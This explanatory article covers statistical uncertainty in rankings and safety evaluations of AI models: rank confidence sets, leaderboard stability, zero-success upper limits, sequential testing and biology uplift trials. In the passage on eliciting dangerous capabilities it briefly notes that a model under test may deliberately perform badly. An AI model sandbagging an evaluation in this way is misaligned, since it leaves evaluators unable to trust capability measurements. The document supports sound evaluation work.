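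Suppose five models each attempt a separate sample of 50 tasks. Model F solves 70%, G 62%, H 56%, J 44% and K 24%. F leads K by 46 points with a standard error of 8.9 points, and the interval runs from about 21 to 71 points. This lead is significant, as are G's lead over K (12 to 64 points) and H's lead over K (6 to 58 points). No other difference is significant, including F's 26-point lead over J, which has an interval from −1 to 53 points.

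K is significantly worse than the top three models, F, G and H, and no other differences are significant. F, G and H could therefore each hold any rank from 1 to 4, J could hold any rank, and K must be fourth or fifth. If all five models had attempted the same 50 tasks, paired tests would probably have separated more of them.

The correction increases the number of tasks needed to separate close models. If F's true lead over G is eight points, an evaluator who makes only that comparison needs about 550 tasks per model for 80% power. Correcting for ten pairs raises that to about 930.

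A ranking of bridges by single condition ratings is even less certain. If each rating has a standard deviation of one point and a different inspector rates each of five bridges, two bridges must be four points apart before the corrected test separates them. So five bridges with ratings between 4 and 7 could be in any order.

### One item or the whole table

The sets above are simultaneous, meaning they cover all five true ranks at once. A marginal set covers the rank of one item that the analyst chose in advance. It requires only the four comparisons with that item, so the Bonferroni value of c falls to about 2.50. F's lead over J is 2.72 standard errors, which exceeds this value and is therefore significant.

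| Model | Score | No correction (c = 1.96) | Marginal set (c = 2.50) | Simultaneous set (c = 2.81) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 70% | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| G | 62% | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| H | 56% | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| J | 44% | 2–4 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| K | 24% | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

A developer who wants to know its own model's rank can use the marginal set. Someone who asks about the leader after seeing the results should use the simultaneous set, because any of the models might have come first by luck. A reader who only wants to compare two particular items needs no correction. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's example is parents choosing between two local schools. For such comparisons they draw narrower intervals, about ±1.39 standard errors when the standard errors are equal, so that two intervals fail to overlap exactly when a 5% test finds a difference.

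Chetverikov and colleagues applied both kinds of set to the 2018 mathematics results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its 95% marginal set runs from 7 to 23. Germany's simultaneous set runs from 7 to 24. The ranks at the bottom of the table are much clearer. Colombia is 37th, and Mexico and Chile have only two possible ranks each. Every country tested a large sample of students, but the scores in the middle of the table are so close together that even small errors leave many ranks possible.

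Bonferroni's correction is somewhat stricter than necessary, because the comparisons share the same scores. The csranks software instead simulates random errors for all the scores and records the largest difference between any two, in standard errors. It repeats this many times and sets c so that 95% of these largest differences fall below it. For the five models, c would be about 2.73, and F's lead over J would fall just short of that threshold.

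Holm's method tests the differences in order, from the smallest p-value to the largest, and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. When it reaches the difference between F and J, the threshold is 0.05/7, or 0.0071. The p-value is 0.0065, which is below the threshold, so F's simultaneous set shrinks to 1–3 and J's to 2–5. Since one borderline comparison can change two rank sets, the analyst should choose the method before seeing the results. Chetverikov and colleagues add that the method must also limit the chance of getting the direction of a difference wrong.

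Pairwise tests can also miss patterns that involve several items. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that tests possible orderings of whole groups, so several small differences can together provide evidence. In the paper's simulations, this seemed to work better than pairwise tests when the true scores were close together or the data were noisy. But the number of orderings grows so fast with the number of items that large tables need shortcuts or approximations.

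### Counting the possible orders

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) starts from intervals for the scores. One item ranks above another only if its whole interval lies higher. Pairs with overlapping intervals are left undecided, and any complete ranking consistent with this partial order remains possible. If all the intervals simultaneously contain their true scores in 95% of repeated studies, the set of possible rankings contains the true ranking in at least 95% of them.

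For the five models, a Bonferroni correction requires a 99% interval for each score. Only F's and G's intervals lie entirely above K's, which leaves 40 of the 120 possible orders. Testing the differences between scores directly also puts H above K and leaves 30 orders. Rising's method is more cautious because it checks for overlap, which misses some significant differences.

The list of possible orders contains information that separate rank ranges lose. Under Rising's method, F's range is 1–4 and K's is 3–5. These ranges allow K to be third and F fourth, but the intervals rule that out. Together, the five ranges allow 48 orders, eight of which contradict the intervals.

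Rising suggests measuring uncertainty by the share of all orders that remain possible, but this share is hard to interpret for a long table. In Rising's example ranking of the 50 US states and Washington, DC, by average commuting time, about 10²⁷ orders remain possible, which is less than one in 10³⁹ of all orders. That share makes the ranking look almost certain, even though 38 of the 51 places belong to a single group that the intervals can't divide into a higher and a lower part.

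### Ranks from small samples

These calculations all use normal approximations for the scores, which can fail on small tests. For counts, csranks includes an exact method, designed for opinion polls, that also works for incidents that occur independently. Suppose five equally exposed pipelines have had 9, 4, 3, 1 and 0 incidents. For each pair, the method tests whether the incidents are split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would plausibly split them, then applies Holm's correction. After the correction, only the 9-to-0 split is uneven enough to show a difference between two pipelines. The pipeline with nine incidents could therefore rank anywhere from first to fourth, the one with none could rank from second to fifth, and the other three could hold any rank.

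Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's simulation method can also understate the uncertainty in ranks when items are nearly tied. Suppose two models are equally good, but one happens to lead by 1.5 standard errors. A bootstrap treats that lead as real and puts the lucky model first in about 93% of resamples. Al Mohamad and colleagues note that Bayesian methods usually have a related problem, because their priors assume that exact ties never happen.

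*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) proposes a method for building confidence sets for ranks with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. It treats the data as generated from the true scores and random noise. If analysts knew the noise, they could work backwards to the true scores and rank them. The method therefore simulates many possible sets of noise and works backwards from each to a candidate ranking. To keep the calculation manageable, it limits how many pairs a candidate may reverse from the observed order. Chandra and Xie say the method still works when the true scores are very close, though they assume that no two are exactly equal. The analyst must also be able to simulate the noise realistically, so the guarantee does not cover sources of error that the model omits.

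### The rank spread on Chatbot Arena

LMArena publishes one of the best-known rankings of AI models, Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other. It once calculated each score's 95% interval by bootstrap and now uses a formula based on the central limit theorem.

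LMArena reports a rank spread beside each model's rank. The best rank in the spread is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limits are above the model's lower limit.

For the five invented models, this rule gives the same ranges as the Bonferroni correction for ten pairs, partly by coincidence. When two scores have equal and independent errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 2.77 standard errors of the difference, close to the 2.81 that the correction requires for five models. For 100 models, which form 4,950 pairs, the correction requires 4.42. LMArena describes no correction for the number of models, so its spreads don't have 95% coverage for a whole table of that size.

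A gap between two scores can be real but very small. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the tenth model on the text leaderboard of 22 October 2026 had a score of 1,495.6 and an interval of 1,490.2 to 1,500.9, based on 20,506 votes. For LMArena's rule to separate it from a model with an equally wide interval, their scores would need to be about 11 points apart, a lead that means winning about 51.5% of votes. With the correction for 100 models, the gap would have to be about 17 points.

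LMArena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is wrong in some cases. In the invented example, F's spread is 1–4 and K's is 4–5. Both spreads include rank 4, but F's score interval (57% to 83%) is far above K's (12% to 36%). Scores and their intervals are a better basis for comparing two models than rank spreads.

Two copies of the same model can also get different ranks. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed a claim that resubmitting a model could substantially change its score. It said the copies scored within a reasonable confidence interval and its critics had left the intervals out. A difference of that size could still move a copy several places where many models have similar scores.

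### How stable AI rankings are

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 14 benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified had the most software-engineering entries, with 173 that had attempted the same 500 programming tasks. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and ranked all the entries again. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third entry did in 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals of 1 to 6. The three entries tied for fifth place had intervals from 3 to 15 or 16.

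To reduce the bootstrap's problem with near-ties, Xu and colleagues drew only 268 tasks at a time instead of 500. Smaller samples contain more noise, so a model with a lucky lead comes first in fewer of them. This only partly corrects the problem, because a model that leads an equal rival by 1.5 standard errors would still come first about 86% of the time, instead of 93%. When models really do differ, the smaller samples make their ranks look less certain than samples of 500 would.

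They also sorted the entries into tiers of models whose rank intervals share at least one rank. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 9 |
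| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 |

More tasks generally make it easier to rank models, but the gaps between the models matter too. A single leader was identifiable on Tau2 Telecom with 114 tasks, while the top nine models on SWE-bench Multilingual could not be separated with 300. The analysis used one set of recorded results for each model, so it excludes the variation from rerunning the models.

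How certain a ranking looks also depends on what the analyst treats as a sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. With 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, each model gave 570,000 answers. Each model had a single possible rank when the analysis treated every answer as independent. But when it treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all possible subjects, the sets of possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. Varying the prompt wording made much less difference. The single ranks hold only for those questions and prompts, so someone choosing a model for a new subject needs the wider sets.

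The same models can also be easier to rank on one test than on another. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) presents rank intervals that stay valid however often an evaluator checks the results. These intervals determined every rank on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but could not separate the top two models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, or on ACEBench, a test of tool use.

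Choices in the analysis can also change models' ranks. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that Elo, the chess rating system that Chatbot Arena once used, has a setting for how much one win or loss changes the ranking. Some choices have little effect. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), removing tied comparisons left the rankings unchanged on three datasets and swapped two pairs among 45 models on a fourth. An evaluator can report such checks beside the rank sets, but a ranking that stays the same under a different method can still change with a new sample of tasks.

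### Tiers, top groups and probabilities

Tiers are easier to read than rank sets, but their meaning depends on the rule that creates them. Xu and colleagues' rule would put all five invented models in one tier because all their simultaneous rank sets include rank 4. Yet F, G and H are each significantly better than K. A tier's size also depends on the confidence level. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 models with 80% intervals to 24 with 95% intervals.

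Rising's stricter rule requires every item in a higher group to be above every item in a lower one. Readers can then rely on the boundaries between groups, but the groups may be very large. The five invented models would again form a single group, this time because J cannot be distinguished from any of the others.

An inspector with time for a few extra inspections may only need to know which items could be among the riskiest. Chetverikov and colleagues calculate a set that contains the whole true top group with 95% confidence. For the top five countries in the PISA ranking, the set contains 12 countries. For the two most capable of the invented models, it would contain F, G, H and J. This approach suits a regulator who would rather check some safe items than miss a dangerous one, but it doesn't show which items in the set to check first.

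Probabilities can provide that order. With uniform priors, the chance of being among the top two is about 96% for F, 73% for G, 29% for H and 2% for J. J is therefore in the top-two set more because the method is cautious than because J is likely to rank there. The probabilities depend on the prior, and adding a strong new model would lower all of them without changing how dangerous F is.

None of these summaries shows whether a difference is large enough to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin and counting one model as better only if the data show that its lead exceeds that margin. With a margin of ten points, F and G would still rank above K, but H would not, because its lead could be as small as six points. An evaluator who ranks models by dangerous capability could set the margin at the smallest difference that would change the required safeguards.

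## When a test can show that a capability or defect is absent or below a threshold

A test with no successes can't show that the success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. If a model succeeds at a proportion p of some kind of task, the probability that it fails n independent tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

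p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Successes | Exact 95% upper limit | Approximation (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 0 of 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Model E, which failed all 100 of its tasks, could therefore have a true success rate of up to 3%. These limits are one-sided and allow a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of this, which raises the upper limit for 0 of 10 from 26% to 31%. Evaluators should say which kind of limit they report.

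The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 requests, each worded in ten ways. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the evaluator has run only 52 independent trials, and the upper limit is 5.6% instead of 0.57%. Kaur calculates that even a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 related prompts leaves only about 29% of the nominal sample size. For 520 prompts, that would put the limit at roughly 1.9%. Kaur recommends a model that represents the grouping directly, because the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

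When an inspector reports no defect, the defect may be absent or the inspector may have missed it. Suppose an inspector reports no cracks in 100 welds. The calculation gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate at which this inspector reports cracks. If the inspector finds only 3.9% of cracked welds, as in Moore and colleagues' study, up to about three quarters of the welds could be cracked. If the inspector finds 90% of them, the upper limit on the share of cracked welds is 3.3%.

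### Why inspectors must find 29 flaws out of 29

The demonstration test for inspectors, which requires them to find all 29 of 29 flaws, uses the same calculation with misses in place of successes. An inspector who detects 90% of the kind of flaw tested would find all 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28 flaws the probability would be 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number that keeps the probability below 5%. An inspector who passes has shown, with 95% confidence, that they detect more than 90% of flaws of that kind.

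Many good inspectors fail this test. An inspector with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding every flaw, and one needs a rate of about 99.2% to have an 80% chance of passing. Allowing some misses gives good inspectors a better chance of passing, but the test then needs more flaws. Finding 45 of 46 flaws, or 59 of 61, supports the same claim, and the inspector with a 95% detection rate would pass these versions 32% and 41% of the time.

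Retests weaken the guarantee. If an inspector with a 90% detection rate can try three times and needs to pass only once, the chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 13%. The chance of passing also rises when a developer reruns a failed safety test until the model passes and reports only the last run.

### Above or below a threshold

Suppose a developer treats a capability as present if a model succeeds in at least 5 of 10 runs. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure are equally likely, and 386 of them contain four successes or fewer. The test therefore misses this model 38% of the time. The opposite error is also possible, since a model with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of at least five successes.

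A developer who wants to claim that a model's success rate is below 50% should assume it is 50% or more and check whether the data contradict this. In a test of ten attempts, a model with a 50% success rate would have two or fewer successes 5.5% of the time, and one or none 1.1% of the time. At the 5% significance level, only zero or one success supports the claim.

| True success rate | Chance of clearing the model with fewer than 5 successes | Chance of clearing it with 0 or 1 success |
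|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 74% |
| 20% | 97% | 38% |
| 30% | 85% | 15% |
| 40% | 63% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 1% |
| 60% | 17% | 0.2% |

The stricter rule almost never clears a model whose true rate is above the threshold, but it also fails to clear most models with a true rate of 20%. More runs reduce this problem. With 18 runs, five or fewer successes support the claim, and a model with a true rate of 20% has a result in that range 87% of the time.

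A developer needs far more data to show that a model is below a threshold when the model's true rate is close to it. If the true rate is 45% and the threshold is 50%, the developer needs about 620 independent tasks for an 80% chance of showing this. AISI similarly says that confidence in an argument that a system lacks a dangerous capability should fall as the test results approach the threshold.

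### Fewer trials, and many capabilities at once

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat claims that a rate is below a safety threshold as one-sided tests. They derive exact tests and power curves and apply them to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

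A test can be so small that no result would support the claim. Suppose a developer runs ten trials to show that a model's success rate is below 10%. A model with a rate of exactly 10% would fail all ten 35% of the time, so the developer can calculate in advance that even zero successes would give a p-value of 0.35.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose using the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two specific rates fit the results so far and lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They report that it is as reliable as a test of fixed length but needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability.

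Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the evaluator wants to be able to clear a model whose rate is 20%. A failure is 1.6 times as likely at 20% as at 50% (0.8/0.5), and a success is 0.4 times as likely (0.2/0.5). The evaluator multiplies these ratios as the runs come in. For a 5% chance of a false clearance and 80% power, the standard rule is to clear the model when the product reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and to stop without clearing it when the product falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

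This works out as a simple points system. The evaluator adds one point for each failure and subtracts two for each success, clears the model at +6, and stops without clearing it at −4 or below. A model with a true success rate of 50% has a 4.9% chance of passing, and a model with a rate of 20% has an 86% chance. Those chances are almost the same as in the fixed 18-run test, but testing the model with the 20% rate takes only about 11 runs on average, or 37% fewer, though a single test can still take more than 18.

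The evaluator has to choose both rates and both stopping points in advance. Stopping early also invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, suggests using confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true rate, so the intervals stay valid whenever the evaluator stops.

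Bukkapatnam and Karuturi add corrections for testing several capabilities. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 unrelated capabilities and an evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the evaluator has a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. A Bonferroni correction lowers the error rate for each test to 0.25%. To show that a harm rate is below 1%, the evaluator would then need 597 trials without harm per capability instead of 299.

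Whether a correction for multiple tests is necessary depends on the claim. A developer who will release a model only if it passes all 20 tests doesn't need one. A model above any one threshold would have to pass the test for that capability, so its chance of release is at most 5%. A developer who publishes a list of the capabilities that tested below their thresholds does need a correction, because each entry adds a chance of error.

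### When a clean result is informative

Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. In the 2026 preprint, Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one of them half the other. A clean result on n prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))ⁿ,

where p is the higher rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench favours the lower one by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, so a clean result is nearly as likely under either. The table gives the number of clean prompts that different standards of evidence require.

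| Standard | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour half the rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Favour half the rate by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Favour half the rate by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Under 5% chance of a clean result at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough to meet every standard in the table at a harm rate of 1%, but only the weakest at 0.1% and none at 0.01%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare catastrophic ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result would shift the odds by less than a factor of two for harm rates below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur says developers should look for other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

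These numbers depend on comparing each rate with half of it. If a 1% rate were compared with 0.1% instead, a factor of 100 would take 509 prompts rather than 915. An evaluator therefore has to state both rates.

Kaur says that at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. This is easy to misunderstand because both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate would give two or three, so a single one also suggests the safer model. At 0.1%, a single harmful answer does favour the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

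Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. A one-sided test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power.

Skilled testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that would elicit harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign failed, the odds that the model was acceptable would rise by a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1). A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence if the harm rate per prompt were 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Even when a campaign usually succeeds against dangerous models, its failure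 is therefore strong evidence only if it fails much more often against acceptable ones.

An expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the last. To repeat the trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different expert, or at least without using anything learned from the first attempt.

To estimate how often a set of tests would detect a dangerous capability, the evaluator needs to try them on a model known to have it. Engineers do the same when they plant cracks in a test course to see how many an inspection finds. The method is less reliable for AI, because the capability may be harder to elicit from the model under test than from the reference model, or the model under test may deliberately perform badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't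 establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited its best performance. Further training or better software tools could later let a model succeed at tasks it had failed.

This objection narrows the claim but doesn't make the zero-event limit wrong. Model E's 3% limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted with the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluator used. To claim more, an evaluator needs separate evidence that stronger methods wouldn't have changed the result.

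### Uplift trials

Developers also want to know whether AI helps people do dangerous things. An uplift trial compares people who have AI help on a task with people who don't. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, so a claim that AI provided no uplift is subject to the errors in both.

Early trials were too small to show that a capability was absent or below a threshold. In a 2024 report, the research institute RAND described an exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. If the teams were split seven and eight, the exercise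 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

OpenAI's study from the same year had 100 participants, half of them biology experts and half students. Participants with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher on average than those with only the internet, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant difference. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected that the company's correction for multiple comparisons had made the result look more reassuring than it was. Such a correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. That trade-off is less attractive when the effect is a danger, and researchers should decide how to balance the two errors before they see the data.

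In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people's work in a real laboratory rather than their written plans. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in 2025, participants worked on harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks.

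Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9.9 to +6.9. The data are therefore compatible both with AI preventing most of the successes and with AI doubling the success rate.

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. They calculated that, at this rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. To detect a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power, a trial needs about 430 people per arm with a two-sided test, or 340 with the one-sided test this trial used.

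Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions (p = 0.025), but it would not be after a correction for the four tasks tested separately. The researchers argued against a correction because each task measures a distinct skill. Excluding dropouts can also make the groups less comparable, since AI might affect who stays.

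The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. These step results are more informative than the few final successes, but they are much weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons because the same people appear at every step.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Five tasks are a small basis for predicting the effect on a new one. The estimate doesn't contradict the AI group's slightly lower completion rate, because it draws on all five tasks, including those where that group did better.

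A computer-based study with models from the same period found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology questions and computing tasks, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. However, ten people did most of the question-and-answer work, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Even if the effect is that large, answering biology questions is a different outcome from completing laboratory work, so a developer can't substitute one study for the other.

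One explanation for the gap is that novices lacked practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found another when they reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right DNA fragments, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

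That percentage could overstate how well the others would have done with correct advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. It also comes from only 29 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Still, bad advice could account for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial's result may not hold for those models. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

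Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tried to make uplift trials easier to interpret by setting the criteria beforehand. They defined who counted as a non-expert and which parts of an attack a plan had to cover, and they required an effect to be statistically significant and large enough to matter. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had AI help. When the researchers tested a model before its release, they confirmed such an effect for radiological attacks but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

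Their study compares separate groups with and without AI to measure how much AI helps people write a plan from scratch. It also compares the plans that one group wrote without AI on the first day with the versions they revised with AI on the second, to measure how much AI helps improve an existing plan. The group without AI didn't return for a second day, so some of the improvement could come from having more time. In the three areas where the researchers confirmed no effect, readers still need to know how large an effect the data could rule out.

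### Ruling out a difference that matters

An equivalence test checks whether the 90% interval for a difference lies entirely within the range of differences too small to matter. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 90% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from about −8.3 to +5.4 percentage points. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI changed the rate by less than ten points in either direction, but doesn't support the same claim for five points.

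Ten percentage points would be a poor margin here because a rise from 6.6% to 16.6% would count as unimportant, although two and a half times as many people would succeed. An analyst who chose the margin after seeing the data could make an inconclusive trial look reassuring.

The margin also differs from the effect researchers use to plan a trial. In *Relevant significance?*, a post about clinical trials, Senn (2025) distinguishes the difference researchers would not like to miss from the smaller one they would be happy to find. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a rise of 21.6 points, but a much smaller rise could be unacceptable. A safety margin should be the largest uplift the developer or regulator will accept.

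Safety claims usually need only one side of the test, because the concern is that AI might make attackers more successful. If AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed with or without it, a trial needs about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points. Ruling out a rise of two points takes about 1,900 per arm. Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring progress through the steps of a task, provided that progress predicts success.

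Pipeline operators can use the same method to claim that a wall has not thinned by more than a stated amount. Suppose an inspector measures 20 marked points twice and finds an average loss of 0.02 mm, with a standard error of 0.057 mm. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.12 mm, so the operator can rule out a larger average loss at those points, but a pit between them could still have deepened by much more.

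A developer might also want to show that a new model is no more dangerous than one already in use. Suppose both attempt the same 400 tasks. The new model solves 20 that the old one fails and fails 16 that the old one solves. Its success rate is therefore one percentage point higher, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and the one-sided upper limit for the difference is about 3.5 points. The new model would pass if the developer had set a margin of five points.

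Repeating this comparison with each release can let small increases add up. If five successive models were each four points more capable than the one before, every one of them would pass given enough tasks, but the last would be 20 points above the original. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new model with the same original model or with a fixed limit.

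## What a confidence interval leaves out

An evaluator can calculate a confidence interval correctly and still report a score that is far from the truth. Suppose a model can complete 60% of some kind of dangerous task, but a badly configured tool lowers its success rate in the test to 50%. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contains the true 60% about half the time. With 400 tasks, it does so only about 2% of the time, because the interval is half as wide and still centred near 50%.

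One objection to putting intervals on AI scores rests on cases like this. Sampling error is often the smaller problem, and running more tasks doesn't fix a poor measure. Readers may treat a bare score as rough but assume that a range with a stated confidence level covers all the uncertainty. In the example, running 300 extra tasks makes readers more confident in a range that is more likely to be wrong. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticizes one of the best-known measurements of AI progress. It argues that "a sheen of rigor" persuades even experts to trust the measurement, despite its contrived tasks and small, biased sample of people. One of the measurement's main authors partly agrees, writing for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

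A confidence interval that covers only sampling error is still worth reporting, as long as it is labelled with the errors it covers. Omitting it would not remove the other errors, and a bare 50% looks more exact than a range of 40% to 60%. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so sampling error sets a minimum for the total. When a gap between two models is within sampling error, readers can reject the claim that it shows a difference without first settling how good the test is.

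### How METR estimates a time horizon

The measurement that Transformer criticised is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit research organisation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

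METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

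ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take 1.2 hours, 50% of those that take 12 hours and 40% of those that take 24.

Long horizons are hard to tell apart when the curve is this shallow. A model with a 24-hour horizon and the same β would complete 60% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with 50% for the first model. An evaluator with only 12-hour tasks would need nearly 400 of them per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

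METR calculates its confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap like AISI's, but it resamples families of similar tasks as well as tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore includes the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calls this the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions. So sampling error is not obviously the smaller problem for time horizons.

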